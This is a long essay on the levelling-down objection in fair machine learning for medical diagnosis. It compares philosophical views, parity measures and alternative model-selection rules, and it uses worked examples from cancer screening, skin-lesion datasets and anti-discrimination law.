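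A simple measure of distance from the ideal would still count lowering the better-off half from 150 to 125 as an improvement, even though it helps nobody. Christiano and Braynen avoid this with a rule that always counts a state as less unjust than another if some people do better in it and nobody does worse. In diagnosis, their rule would rank a model that finds 800 cancers in each group below one that finds 900 in group A and 800 in group B, if nothing else differs. The rule avoids the levelling-down objection, but only because it makes concern for welfare part of what equality means.

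Pluralists, who value both equality and welfare, accept the first step but point out that "better in one respect" does not mean "better overall", because the loss of welfare can easily outweigh the gain in equality. Only someone who cared about nothing but equality would have to welcome the disaster. O'Neill considers this answer decisive and notes that Parfit himself offered it.

The pluralist answer still has a drawback. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that the objection severely limits how much weight inequality can have, if its badness adds up in a certain way. An invented example shows how such a limit can arise. One person has a welfare of 150, 99 people have 100, and each point of difference between any two people counts as w points of badness. Lowering the one person to 140 removes 10 points of welfare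 and 990 points of difference. If this change is not to count as an overall improvement, w can be at most 1/99. In a population of a million, w could be at most about one in a million.

The fairness penalty in the training loss has a similar limit. In the earlier example with two equally large groups, making the model worse for the better-served group lowered the total loss once λ was above 0.5. More generally, the limit is that group's share of the patients, so it falls to 0.1 if the group makes up a tenth of them. A developer who picks λ by trial and error may exceed the limit without having decided that equality matters that much.

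### Whether a change can be better if it is better for no one

Temkin accepts the first step and attacks the second, which he calls the Slogan. He thinks the Slogan gives the objection most of its force, and that people rarely examine it because it seems too obvious. Economists rely on something like it when they say that it must be irrational to forgo a Pareto improvement.

One of his counterexamples concerns desert. It compares two worlds in which saints are equally well off. In the first, vicious people flourish more than the saints do, and in the second, everyone gets what they deserve. Most people would say that the first world is worse in at least one respect, even though it is worse for nobody. Another counterexample concerns future people. A policy that affects who will be born may lead to people who are less happy and yet be worse for none of them, because they would not have existed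 otherwise.

Defenders of the Slogan can answer the second example by comparing how well people fare in each outcome, whoever they are. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, replies that this wider principle still fails in the case of the saints and sinners. The principle also excludes any value beyond people's welfare, such as truth, beauty or justice.

Temkin places equality among these values because he considers it a kind of fairness. In his view, it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. He imagines that a few people stumble on rare berries that make them immortal. A child who still has to die could rightly complain that this is unfair, even though the berries did her no harm. He also accepts the implication that it is in one respect worse if only some people are blind than if everyone is, but he does not think it would be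 better overall to blind the rest.

In *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*, Ramsay (2005) defends the second step by arguing that freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights all matter because of what they do for people, but that equality of outcome can't be explained this way. Desert looks like the harder case for this defence, since punishing the sinners in Temkin's example helps nobody. A third position, which Temkin attributes to John Broome, counts fair treatment as part of welfare. Unfairness is then bad for the person who suffers it, so levelling down does benefit someone and the objection fails.

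This dispute will probably continue, but it matters less in medicine than one might expect. Even on Temkin's view, a hospital has only one reason to level down, and other reasons can outweigh it. If levelling down would cause 100 missed cancers in group A and benefit nobody in group B, a pluralist would have to give fairness extraordinary weight to recommend it.

### If inequality is bad because of its effects

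O'Neill rejects the objection but accepts its conclusion that inequality is not bad in itself. He considers inequality a great evil because of how it affects the way people live together. It marks some people as inferior, lets some dominate others, weakens the self-respect of those at the bottom, encourages servility and undermines fellowship. Reducing inequality usually reduces these harms, so levelling down is nearly always better for somebody in some respect, and the objection's second step does not apply.

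He tests this on three versions of the objection:

- In the weaker version, levelling down ends some servility and domination, but everyone's welfare falls by more than they gain. The change is better in one way and worse overall.
- In the starker version, no individual gains in any way. O'Neill finds this hard to imagine, but thinks that relations between equals could still have a value that goes beyond what any one person gets from them.
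- In the starkest version, everyone falls to the same low level and two groups take turns oppressing each other. Here O'Neill agrees that nothing has improved.

He thinks the starkest version is rare in real societies. But levelling down a diagnostic model comes close to it. Patients seldom know how sensitive a model is for their group, so quietly raising group A's threshold would not end stigma or domination, or show group B more respect. If the gap becomes public, patients in group B may conclude that the hospital cares less about them. But they would have little reason to change their minds if the hospital responded only by missing more cancers in group A.

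O'Neill also denies that deontic egalitarians are safe from the objection. Parfit had thought they were, because they make claims about what people should do and don't compare outcomes. O'Neill restates the objection to cover actions, saying that it seems absurd to have any reason to bring about equality when doing so makes everybody worse off. A deontic egalitarian could reply that the duty is to treat people as equals, which need not involve giving them equal amounts, or that there is only ever a duty to level up. O'Neill thinks little of egalitarianism remains in either reply.

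### What parity measures assume

Developers who use parity measures rarely mean to take a side in this debate. Mittelstadt and colleagues, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the result "strict egalitarianism by default". Because researchers measure fairness only as a gap between groups, equality is the only value their techniques can promote.

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2023), in *Does the End Justify the Means?*, set out what each fairness measure assumes about people's moral claims. Demographic parity treats the groups as equally deserving of a positive prediction, whether or not their members are ill. Equalised odds makes this assumption only about people with the same true condition. In one of their examples, a model decides who gets preventive treatment for a deadly disease, and the treatment has severe side effects. Whether a positive prediction helps or harms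 a patient therefore depends on whether it is correct. Such a patient has a claim to a correct prediction, and it is hard to see how giving other people more wrong predictions could satisfy that claim.

The most promising defence of parity treats it as a deontic principle, on which a hospital owes equal error rates to the people whose images it classifies, even though equality does not make the outcome better. Defenders can therefore accept that levelling down improves nothing. This answers Parfit's version of the objection but not O'Neill's, which concerns what reason a hospital has to act. A hospital plausibly does owe all its patients equal concern, but it can show that concern by trying equally hard to diagnose everyone correctly, which may still leave the error rates unequal if the diagnosis is harder in one group.

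Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, argues that unequal rates are not even part of what is wrong with discrimination. The paper is about indirect discrimination, where a system ignores people's group but its decisions still put one group at a disadvantage. Thomsen considers three kinds of parity, using a model that classifies tumours as benign or malignant:

- Equal shares of positive results (demographic parity). When malignant tumours are more common in one group, a hospital could satisfy this rule only by misdiagnosing people.
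- Equal accuracy. Suppose the model is right for 99% of the majority and 95% of a minority, and nobody can improve the second figure. With 1,000 patients in each group, the hospital could reach parity only by misdiagnosing 40 more people in the majority.
- Equal proportions of misses and false alarms among the errors. Suppose an untreated tumour kills patients in the majority but not those in the minority, and that the model's errors are mostly false alarms in the majority and mostly misses in the minority. Turning some of the majority's false alarms into misses would bring the proportions closer together, but more people would die.

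In each case, Thomsen sees no reason to move towards parity, so a lack of parity can't be what makes a model discriminatory. Telic egalitarians might answer that parity is still better in one respect. Thomsen replies that their theories concern how well people's whole lives go, and that an error rate is a poor guide to that. Parity measures are also symmetrical, so making a model worse for a privileged majority counts as the same progress as making it worse for a disadvantaged minority, which few egalitarians would accept.

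Thomsen proposes instead that indirect discrimination is bad when and because it causes harm. If developers could improve a model for the minority without making it worse for the majority and don't, the patients it misdiagnoses suffer an avoidable harm. If nobody could do better for the minority, the unequal treatment itself harms no one, however large the gap. The difficult case is a model that developers can improve for one group only by making it worse for the other. Changing it may only shift harm from one group to the other, and here Thomsen considers how vulnerable each group is to the errors.

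This account explains the tumour cases well, but it depends heavily on which alternatives count. Thomsen accepts that a system causes harm if people could do better without it. So if a different kind of scan would have served both groups, a hospital can't rule out harm by showing that its developers trained the model well.

Others defend equal error rates outright. In a 2021 paper, *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler and colleagues argue that nobody can adequately justify an unequal distribution of prediction errors. They see no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher chance of error than others. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss the paper and object that this argument ignores the harm of making a model worse for the better-served group.

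The argument works if the number of errors is fixed and somebody has to decide who bears them. It would also be a good reason to choose the more equal of two models with the same overall accuracy. But a difference between groups can be justified on grounds other than desert or need. A hospital may leave group B with more errors because it has no way to reduce them, and because missing more cancers in group A would not help group B. Group B's patients could still reasonably ask the hospital to keep looking for a better test.

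Hertweck, Heitz and Loi give parity a more modest role in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*. A theory of justice describes how benefits should ideally go to individuals, but no real system reaches that ideal, so some people always get less than they should. They propose checking how close a system comes to the ideal for individuals, and using group measures to check whether the remaining shortfalls are spread fairly between groups.

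In diagnosis, the ideal is presumably a correct result for every patient. Levelling down can then pass the second check while doing worse on the first, because it evens out errors by adding more. This fits Mittelstadt and colleagues' view that a parity measure is useful as a warning that a model may be harming one group, but becomes a problem when developers use it to choose which model to deploy.

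### Accuracy, harm and health

The case against levelling down is stronger in medicine than in many other areas, but it relies on three assumptions that do not always hold.

Theories of justice mostly deal with rivalrous goods, such as donor kidneys, where one person's share leaves less for others. Diagnostic accuracy is different because a correct diagnosis for a patient in group A normally takes nothing from group B. Exceptions include a shared model that has to compromise between groups, and a hospital with too few follow-up scans for everyone it flags.

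Triage is another exception. If a model flags X-rays for a radiologist to read first, one patient can move up the queue only if another moves down. Thomsen describes a similar case in which a university uses a system to rank applicants for 100 places, and retraining it changes who gets in but not how many. In triage, flagging fewer patients in group A would shorten the wait for ill patients in group B, so the loss to group A might be justified.

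The queue is a positional good, meaning its value to a person depends on their rank. *Priority and Position* argues that health is not positional in this way, even when people value it as a means to jobs or self-respect. It also argues that levelling down positional goods to help people with less can be self-defeating, because the waste gradually reduces the value of what they have. For instance, a hospital that weakens a detector for group A may lose the starting point for one that works in group B.

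Even with a rivalrous good, equal shares can be the worst choice. Hertweck and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only 40 units are available. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, whereas giving five units each to eight people can save those eight.

Another assumption is that lost accuracy harms patients. It usually does, but the size of the harm depends on what doctors do with the result. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of rabies, where doctors treat the patient even after a negative test because an error would be so harmful. A less accurate test would then change little for the patient. They also point to evidence that screening mammography leads to unnecessary treatment, including surgery, so more positive results are not always better. In the earlier example with 2,000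 cancers, levelling down spared healthy people some false alarms, but not enough to make up for the missed cancers.

Parity improves a disadvantaged group's relative position only if the model serves that group worse, which people often assume when they defend parity as a way of helping disadvantaged groups. The assumption often holds. Chest X-ray models, for example, underdiagnosed Black patients and Medicaid patients. But the model served patients with dark skin better in one of the skin-photograph tests, and Black and Asian people better in some of the heart-scan tests. Levelling down in either case would have made the model worse for a group that may already get worse care.

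A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose people in group A average 70 years in good health and people in group B average 65, and that levelling down costs the better-served group a tenth of a year on average. If the model serves A better, the health gap shrinks from 5 years to 4.9, though nobody in B is any healthier. If it serves B better, the gap grows to 5.1 years. The gap in model performance closes either way, so an egalitarian who cares about health can't judge the change from error rates alone. (The priority view, which the next section takes up, also looks at how well off people are, but sees no gain in either case because nobody benefits.)

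### Reasons to accept a loss

Mittelstadt and colleagues reject most levelling down, but they describe two situations in which it might be justified. One is when it removes an entrenched advantage. American colleges have traditionally given prestigious men's sports teams far more money than women's teams, and most could not afford to fund every team at that level, so equality may require cutting the men's budgets to a level the college can afford for all. Cutting works here because money is scarce and the men's share prevents equal funding.

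The medical parallel is a hospital's budget for expert labelling. If nearly all of it has gone on images from group A, moving some to group B may leave A with a slightly worse model than it would otherwise have had. Group B benefits, so this is a trade-off and not levelling down in the strict sense. Mittelstadt and colleagues think the argument seldom applies to accuracy itself. They compare accuracy with the vote, since taking the vote away from men would not have given it to women.

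In the other situation, levelling down creates pressure to improve the model. A developer could deliberately lower its performance for the better-served group, so that no buyer can have a highly accurate model for some patients while ignoring the rest. The developer would then have to improve it for the worse-served group before selling it. This pressure is greatest when the better-served patients are also the largest market or have the most political influence.

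This tactic is modelled on a decision by Benton County, Oregon, to stop issuing marriage licences to anyone during a lawsuit over same-sex marriage. The county meant the halt to last only until the courts ruled on whether the state's marriage law was valid, and gay and lesbian residents saw it as a step towards gaining the right to marry.

Couples can marry later, but a patient with a missed cancer may not get a second chance. Suppose levelling down means that 100 more cancers a year are missed in group A, and the improvement it is meant to prompt would find 50 more a year in group B. A year of levelling down would then have to bring that improvement forward by more than two years to gain more detections than it loses. The pressure can't work if the images from group B contain too little information, because the makers then can't improve the model's results for that group. A hospital could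 also apply pressure by refusing to use the model for anyone, which a later section discusses. It would then not have to give patients results that it had made worse on purpose.

Pressure to improve a model also depends on someone noticing that performance was levelled down. Mittelstadt and colleagues believe that the vast majority of levelling down in machine learning is unintentional and invisible, a by-product of how developers measure gaps. A buyer who sees only that the gap has closed will think the problem is solved and may stop asking for a better model.

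### The message that levelling down sends

Court cases on levelling down show that it can insult the people it is supposed to treat equally. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them instead of letting Black and white residents swim together. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, the Court reasoned that residents had no right to a pool and the city had no duty to run one.

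The closure made access equal because no resident could use a public pool any more. Black residents had gained nothing, and the city had shown that it would rather give up its pools than share them. The legal scholar Deborah Brake, whose work Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on, argues that decisions like this can confirm the inferior status that the original inequality expressed. O'Neill's concern for how people live together would therefore count against closing the pools, although it is one of the best arguments for reducing inequality in other cases.

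Levelling down can also leave better-off people with an alternative. A Virginia school district responded to a desegregation order by closing its public schools, and private schools for white children opened in their place with public support. The Supreme Court ruled against this in *Griffin v. County School Board* (1964) because of that support. A milder version could happen in medicine if a hospital made a model worse for group A. Patients who could afford a private second opinion would recover part of what they lost, but poorer patients in the same group would not.

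A developer who adds a fairness penalty does not share the motives of the Jackson city government, and most patients would never hear of the penalty. The comparison better fits a hospital that knowingly makes the model worse for group A when it could instead work on getting better images for group B. Group B's patients could then reasonably conclude that the hospital cares more about its fairness score than about their health.

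The Oregon county also took a benefit away from everyone, but its decision conveyed respect. The people whom the old rule had excluded supported the decision, which was supposed to end with their inclusion. A hospital that wanted to level down for similar reasons would have to tell its patients, get the backing of the worse-served group, and say when and how that group's diagnoses would improve. It would also need the consent of patients in the better-served group, since the missed cancers would be theirs.

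## Rules for raising the worse-served group

Most critics of levelling down want developers to level up instead, but that advice rarely narrows the choice to one model. Suppose a developer has trained five models to detect the same cancer in two patient groups, A and B. The groups are the same size, and each includes 1,000 patients with cancer. All five models have the same false positive rate in both groups. Model 1 is the baseline, which the hospital would use if nobody had asked about fairness.

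| Model | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Average | Gap | Sum of cubed miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.850 | 0.10 | 0.0090 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.0160 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.855 | 0.05 | 0.0066 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.865 | 0.11 | 0.0074 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.840 | 0 | 0.0082 |

Models 2 and 5 both have a gap of zero, so a parity measure rates them equally, although model 5 finds 40 more cancers in each group. The measure also ranks model 4 last, even though model 4 is better than the baseline for every group.

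Models 3, 4 and 5 form the Pareto front, meaning that for each of them, no other model in the table performs at least as well in both groups and better in one. A rule for levelling up should choose one of these three, but the rules researchers have proposed choose different ones.

### Maximin and minimax Pareto fairness

Maximin selects the model with the highest sensitivity in its worst-served group, which is model 5. Minimax applies the same idea to errors and selects the model with the lowest miss rate in that group. (Group DRO pursues this goal during training.)

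Both rules can produce ties. A model with sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.84 would score no better than model 5, although it finds 60 more cancers in group A. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, solve this by considering only models on the Pareto front:

chosen model = the model h on the Pareto front with the lowest value of max r(h, g) over all groups g

Here r(h, g) is the model's average loss in group g. Martinez and colleagues say that a model on the front does "no unnecessary harm", because nobody could improve it for one group without making it worse for another. They prove that if a model on the front has equal losses in all groups, as model 5 does, it is the minimax choice. If there is no such model, any model with equal losses is no better for any group than the minimax choice. Policymakers who insist on equality can still get it by making the minimax model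 worse for the better-served groups, and Martinez and colleagues leave that decision to them.

With three or more groups, a model with a smaller gap can be worse for the worst-served group. Suppose one model misses 10%, 20% and 15% of cancers in three groups, and another misses 14%, 21% and 14%. The second model has the smaller gap, at 7 points instead of 10, and both are on the Pareto front because the third group does better under the second model. Minimax selects the first model because its highest miss rate is 20% rather than 21%.

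Martinez and colleagues also show that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the front shrinks to a single point if the same image implies the same risk in every group, or if the image reveals the patient's group. One model is then best for every group, and all these rules select it. The rules lead to different models only when there is a trade-off between groups, as with the shadow that meant a low risk in one group and a high risk in the other.

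When there is a trade-off, maximin puts no limit on what the better-served group can lose. Choosing model 5 over model 3 means finding 10 more cancers in B and missing 40 more in A. Maximin would also rank a model with a sensitivity of 0.841 in both groups above one with 0.99 in A and 0.84 in B, although the first model would miss 149 more cancers in A and find only one more in B.

Maximin needs no floor or weights, but someone still has to choose the groups and the measure. With many small groups, the lowest result may be due to chance, and applying the rule will then worsen results for other patients to correct it.

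### Giving extra weight to the group with less

The priority view says that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but other people's benefits still count. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, turn it into a rule for two groups:

score = k × result for the worst-off group + result for the better-off group, with k > 1

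If the results are sensitivities, a weight k below 2 selects model 4, a weight between 2 and 4 selects model 3, and a weight above 4 selects model 5. Maximin is the case in which the weight is infinite.

The rule in the last column of the table cubes each group's miss rate, adds the cubes and selects the model with the lowest total, which is model 3. Cubing gives high miss rates more weight, so at the baseline a small reduction in B's miss rate counts (0.20/0.10)² = 4 times as much as the same reduction in A's. Finding one more cancer in B can therefore justify missing up to about four more in A, and this limit falls as the miss rates get closer.

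The cubed rule belongs to a family that Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives from standard assumptions about how to add up welfare. For two groups of equal size with miss rates a and b, the total harm is:

harm = ((aᵖ + bᵖ)/2)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1

When p is 1, this is the average miss rate, and as p grows it approaches the higher of the two miss rates. In the example, the rule selects model 4 for powers of 1 and 2, model 3 for whole-number powers from 3 to 11, and model 5 for higher powers. Because even squaring and cubing the miss rates can lead to different models, anyone using this rule should be able to justify their choice of power.

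Cousins also shows that minimising harm is generally not the same as maximising benefit. For example, another common way to favour the group with lower sensitivity is to choose the model with the highest product of the two sensitivities, but this selects model 4. Sensitivities of 81% and 83% are proportionally almost the same, while miss rates of 19% and 17% differ noticeably.

These calculations all assume that the worse-served group is also the worse-off group. The priority view gives extra weight to people whose lives are going worse, so if group A has poorer health overall, the extra weight goes to A, and any k above 1 then selects model 4.

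Baumann and colleagues use an invented cancer drug to illustrate why consequences matter. Over the following year, untreated patients lose the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, treated patients with side effects lose 0.8, and treated patients without side effects lose nothing. Treatment helps on average only if a patient has at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Fewer patients in the minority group meet this condition, so equal treatment rates would mean giving the drug to some patients it is likely to harm. A minority patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects would lose 0.56 years on average with the drug and 0.4 without it. Applying maximin to the groups' health instead of their treatment rates would not lead to treating such patients.

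### Minimum rates for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Each group must reach at least a set level t on some measure:

sensitivity in group g ≥ t, for every group g

The developer then selects the most accurate model that meets the constraint, with accuracy measured in this example by average sensitivity. With a floor of 0.82, only models 3 and 5 qualify, and the developer selects model 3 because its average is higher. The developer would select model 4 with a floor of 0.80 and model 5 with a floor of 0.84. No model reaches 0.85.

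Mittelstadt and colleagues compared minimum rates with parity using US census data about income. As they tightened a requirement for equal rates of positive decisions, the rate in the advantaged group kept falling. When they raised a minimum rate instead, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. For the same gap between groups, minimum rates typically gave lower accuracy than parity. These results come from the training data, and the pattern may be less clear for people outside it.

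However, a floor doesn't fully prevent losses. In the example, setting a floor of 0.82 replaces the baseline with model 3, which misses 20 more cancers in group A. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper by Mittelstadt, Wachter, Russell and two colleagues about their fairness toolkit, acknowledges that a group's sensitivity may fall towards the floor if this raises overall accuracy. The toolkit therefore has an optional setting that prevents the share of patients flagged from falling.

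Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) say in *OxEnsemble* that the floor has to be chosen for each deployment, so they tested their method across many possible floors. The method trains 21 small classifiers on different parts of the data, adjusts each one to meet the floor and combines their votes. Averaged over floors from 50% to 100%, its best achievable accuracy was 71.1% on the skin photographs in HAM10000, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. On Fitzpatrick-17k, the figures were 67.7% and 51.3%. These averages do not show what each group gained or lost.

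A floor is also hard to guarantee for a small group. Rystrøm and colleagues give a formula for the sensitivity that a model should reach on m ill patients in a validation set, so that it will probably reach a floor of t on n new ones:

required sensitivity = t + z × √(t(1 − t)(1/m + 1/n))

For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. If the floor for sensitivity is 80% and both sets include 60 ill patients, the model has to reach 92% on the validation set. With 600 in each, 84% is enough. The smallest group in the skin data had only 60 images with the disease, so a hospital that promises a floor to such a group has to aim well above it and accept the extra false alarms.

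### No harm and positive-sum fairness

A no-harm rule compares each group's result with what it would have been under a baseline model h₀:

r(h, g) ≤ r(h₀, g), for every group g

In the example, only model 4 and the baseline satisfy this condition, and model 4 has the higher average. If the developer instead chose the one with the smaller gap, they would pick the baseline, whose gap is one percentage point smaller, even though model 4 is better for both groups. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by first looking for models that beat the baseline in both groups and then comparing the gaps.

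Whether a model passes the no-harm test can depend on the choice of baseline. Tan and colleagues use the ordinarily trained model whose results are closest to the best result for each group, a selection rule that *MEDFAIR* also tested. If all five models in the table came from ordinary training, the best results would be 0.92 and 0.84, the baseline would be model 4, and none of the others would pass. Almost any new model will seem harmless compared with a weak baseline.

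A no-harm rule can also block large gains. Compared with the baseline, a model with a sensitivity of 0.899 in group A and 0.95 in group B would miss one more cancer in A and find 150 more in B, but the rule would exclude it.

Positive-sum fairness is a related idea that explicitly accepts a wider gap if no group loses. Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, look for the best balance between two quantities:

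- The overall gain, which is the new model's performance on all patients minus the baseline's.
- The smallest group gain, which is the lowest of the gains that individual groups get from the new model.

A developer can require both the overall gain and the smallest group gain to be at least zero, so that no group is harmed and overall performance does not fall. In the example, model 4 meets this rule, with an overall gain of 0.015 and a smallest group gain of 0.010. Model 3 has an overall gain of 0.005 but fails the rule because group A loses, making the smallest group gain −0.020.

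Belhadj and colleagues at the medical AI company Lunit tested the idea on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They trained four versions of a 121-layer DenseNet on 237,972 images and compared AUROC across five race groups for lung lesions, pneumonia, pleural effusion and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The baseline used only the image. The second version also received the patient's race, the third was trained to predict race alongside the disease, and the fourth used adversarial training to remove information about race.

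The version that received the patient's race had a higher overall AUROC than the baseline but a wider gap between race groups. For lung lesions, it improved results for every group, so rejecting it because of the gap would have left all of them worse off. Adversarial training narrowed the gap for lung lesions, but at least one group did worse than under the baseline. The version that learned to predict race did worse overall than the baseline, except on pneumonia.

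The study illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence about the models. It shows the results only in graphs, and the test set had 3,403 images. The researchers excluded groups with fewer than five positive or five negative cases, but an AUROC of 0.8 still has a standard error of about 0.12 when a group has only five positive cases. The smallest group gain is especially unreliable because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. Belhadj and colleagues also warn that their approach may favour large groups, because improvements for those groups raise overall performance the most.

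### How much one group can lose for another

The table below shows how many extra missed cancers in group A each rule allows for one more cancer found in group B.

| Rule | Selected model | What somebody has to choose | Extra misses allowed in A per cancer found in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 5 | Groups and measure | No limit while B is worse served |
| Lowest sum of cubed miss rates | 3 | The power | About 4 at the baseline, fewer as the gap narrows |
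| Floor of 0.82, then highest average | 3 | The floor | No limit while B is below the floor and A stays above it, then less than 1 |
| No harm, then highest average | 4 | The baseline | None if A would fall below its baseline |

With weights, everyone can see and dispute how much a gain for one group counts against a loss for the other. A floor makes sense if a test is unsafe below a known sensitivity, and a no-harm rule makes sense if patients already rely on a service that works for them. In each case, whoever sets the weight, floor or baseline can largely determine which model is selected. A developer benefits from a low floor and a weak baseline, so hospitals and patients from both groups should have a say in these values before anyone sees which model each choice favours.

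### Lower thresholds for women in bowel-cancer screening

Bowel-cancer screening is a practical example of levelling up, although the test doesn't use AI. The faecal immunochemical test measures the amount of blood in a stool sample, and people above a threshold usually go on to have a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Women with bowel cancer tend to have less blood in their stool, so a shared threshold misses more of their cancers. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) reviews this case. At the time, the UK used a threshold of 120 micrograms per gram for everyone, while Sweden used 80 for men and 40 for women.

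Sweden's thresholds made detection more equal but also led to more colonoscopies that found nothing. Abdulrahman and Trengove recommend a lower threshold for women but don't say how many more false positives to expect, so it is hard to check their conclusion that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They also report that nearly 25% of the Swedish women who would have tested negative at a shared threshold had bowel cancer. That is far more than expected among women with so little blood in their stool, so the figure may instead be the share of women's detected cancers that only the lower threshold caught.

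Abdulrahman and Trengove consider a lower threshold suitable under these conditions:

- An analysis by group has shown that the test underdiagnoses the group.
- The people running the programme understand what happens to patients with a false positive.
- The follow-up procedure carries little risk and the possible benefit is large.
- A clinician can catch unnecessary referrals.

Bowel screening largely meets these conditions. In one trial, about 12,000 people had a colonoscopy, and none had a perforated bowel or died within 30 days. In England, specialist nurses also check that patients are fit enough for the procedure. Abdulrahman and Trengove add that programmes should keep re-evaluating their thresholds, because patterns of disease change.

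The same conditions can apply to AI. One commercial mammography model flags too many lesions as suspicious in Black patients. Abdulrahman and Trengove suggest that a deliberately higher false positive rate could count as levelling up, but only if the model had previously underdiagnosed these patients. Two readers check every mammogram in the UK programme, which limits the harm from false positives.

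The main obstacle is capacity, because colonoscopies require rooms, equipment and trained staff. A health service could equalise detection without doing more colonoscopies by raising the threshold for men and leaving the women's threshold unchanged. This is levelling down, and Abdulrahman and Trengove reject it as unethical.

The choice is harder if a health service can't add colonoscopies and has to take them from men to offer more to women. Suppose moving 1,500 colonoscopies from men to women would find 30 more cancers in women and miss 50 more in men. A no-harm rule forbids the move, and so does maximising the total number of cancers found. A priority rule that counts women's cancers twice requires it, and so does maximin as long as women remain worse served. *OxonFair* notes that when the number of follow-ups is fixed, maximising the lowest sensitivity equalises sensitivity between the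 groups. Maximin would therefore select parity at 850 in the earlier example with 2,000 cancers and 4,600 follow-up scans.

### Different thresholds and the law

Under Sweden's thresholds, a woman with 60 micrograms of blood per gram of stool qualifies for a colonoscopy and a man with the same result does not. This looks like unequal treatment based on sex. As with a model's scores, the objection is weak if the same result means a higher risk of cancer in women, and much stronger if it does not. The lower detection rate in women fits either possibility. A threshold of 40 for everyone would avoid the objection and find at least as many cancers in both sexes, but require even more colonoscopies.

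Neither US nor EU law appears to have a rule on group-specific thresholds in diagnosis, so what each permits depends on general bans on discrimination. In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money (HHS, 2026). A 2024 rule applies this ban to tools that support decisions about patients, including software and paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Hospitals must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools (The Salus Group, *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*).

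A federal court has since struck down parts of the 2024 rule. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes a judgment about gender identity, so the duties concerning decision tools appear to remain in force. These duties give a hospital a reason to correct a threshold that underdiagnoses one group, but setting a separate threshold for that group may still be unlawful. Race-specific thresholds carry more legal risk than sex-specific ones because US courts review racial classifications by public bodies more strictly.

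EU law is clearer about sex. The preamble to Directive 2004/113, on equal treatment of women and men in access to goods and services, says that differences in health care resulting from physical differences between the sexes are not discrimination. This supports a lower threshold for women if it is set because their cancers leave less blood in the stool. The EU members Sweden and Finland already use sex-specific thresholds, although that doesn't mean a court has approved them.

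The EU's Race Equality Directive, 2000/43, also covers health care but has no similar passage about physical differences. It allows member states to adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. A national screening programme might rely on this to justify a lower threshold for an underdiagnosed group, but it is less clear that a single hospital could do so on its own.

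## What to do when retraining cannot close the gap

When neither a separate threshold nor retraining on the existing data can close a gap, a hospital can look for better data, such as more reliable labels or a different kind of scan. In the meantime, it has to decide which patients to use the model for.

### Biopsied lesions on dark skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, with similar numbers for light, medium and dark skin. Pathologists had examined tissue from every lesion, so the labels did not depend on the lesions' appearance in the photographs. Three existing skin-cancer models were all worse at ranking cancerous lesions above benign ones on dark skin (types 5 and 6) than on light skin (types 1 and 2).

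The researchers fine-tuned two of the models, continuing their training on new images. They used 60% of the photographs for training, 20% to choose the best version and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The table shows AUROC before and after fine-tuning, along with the result for three dermatologists who saw only the photographs.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
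| DeepDerm, original | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| DeepDerm, retrained on its old images with group DRO | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| DeepDerm, fine-tuned on the new images | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 model, original | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| HAM10000 model, fine-tuned on the new images | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Dermatologists' combined votes | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Both models improved for both groups, and much more for patients with dark skin, so this is levelling up. Two other fairness methods had also failed to narrow DeepDerm's gap with the old images. However, all three methods grouped images by source and diagnosis rather than skin tone, so they were an imperfect test of what retraining could achieve.

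The collection contains only 48 cancers on dark skin, so each AUROC for that group has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The slightly higher AUROC for dark skin after fine-tuning could therefore easily be due to chance. The test photographs also came from the same clinics as the new training photographs. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* warns that the collection is too small to produce models that work for all skin types.

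Uncommon diseases explain part of the original gap. They made up 32 of the 48 cancers on dark skin, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. When the researchers left them out, DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model still did worse on dark skin, but the third model did not, though this comparison included only 16 cancers on dark skin.

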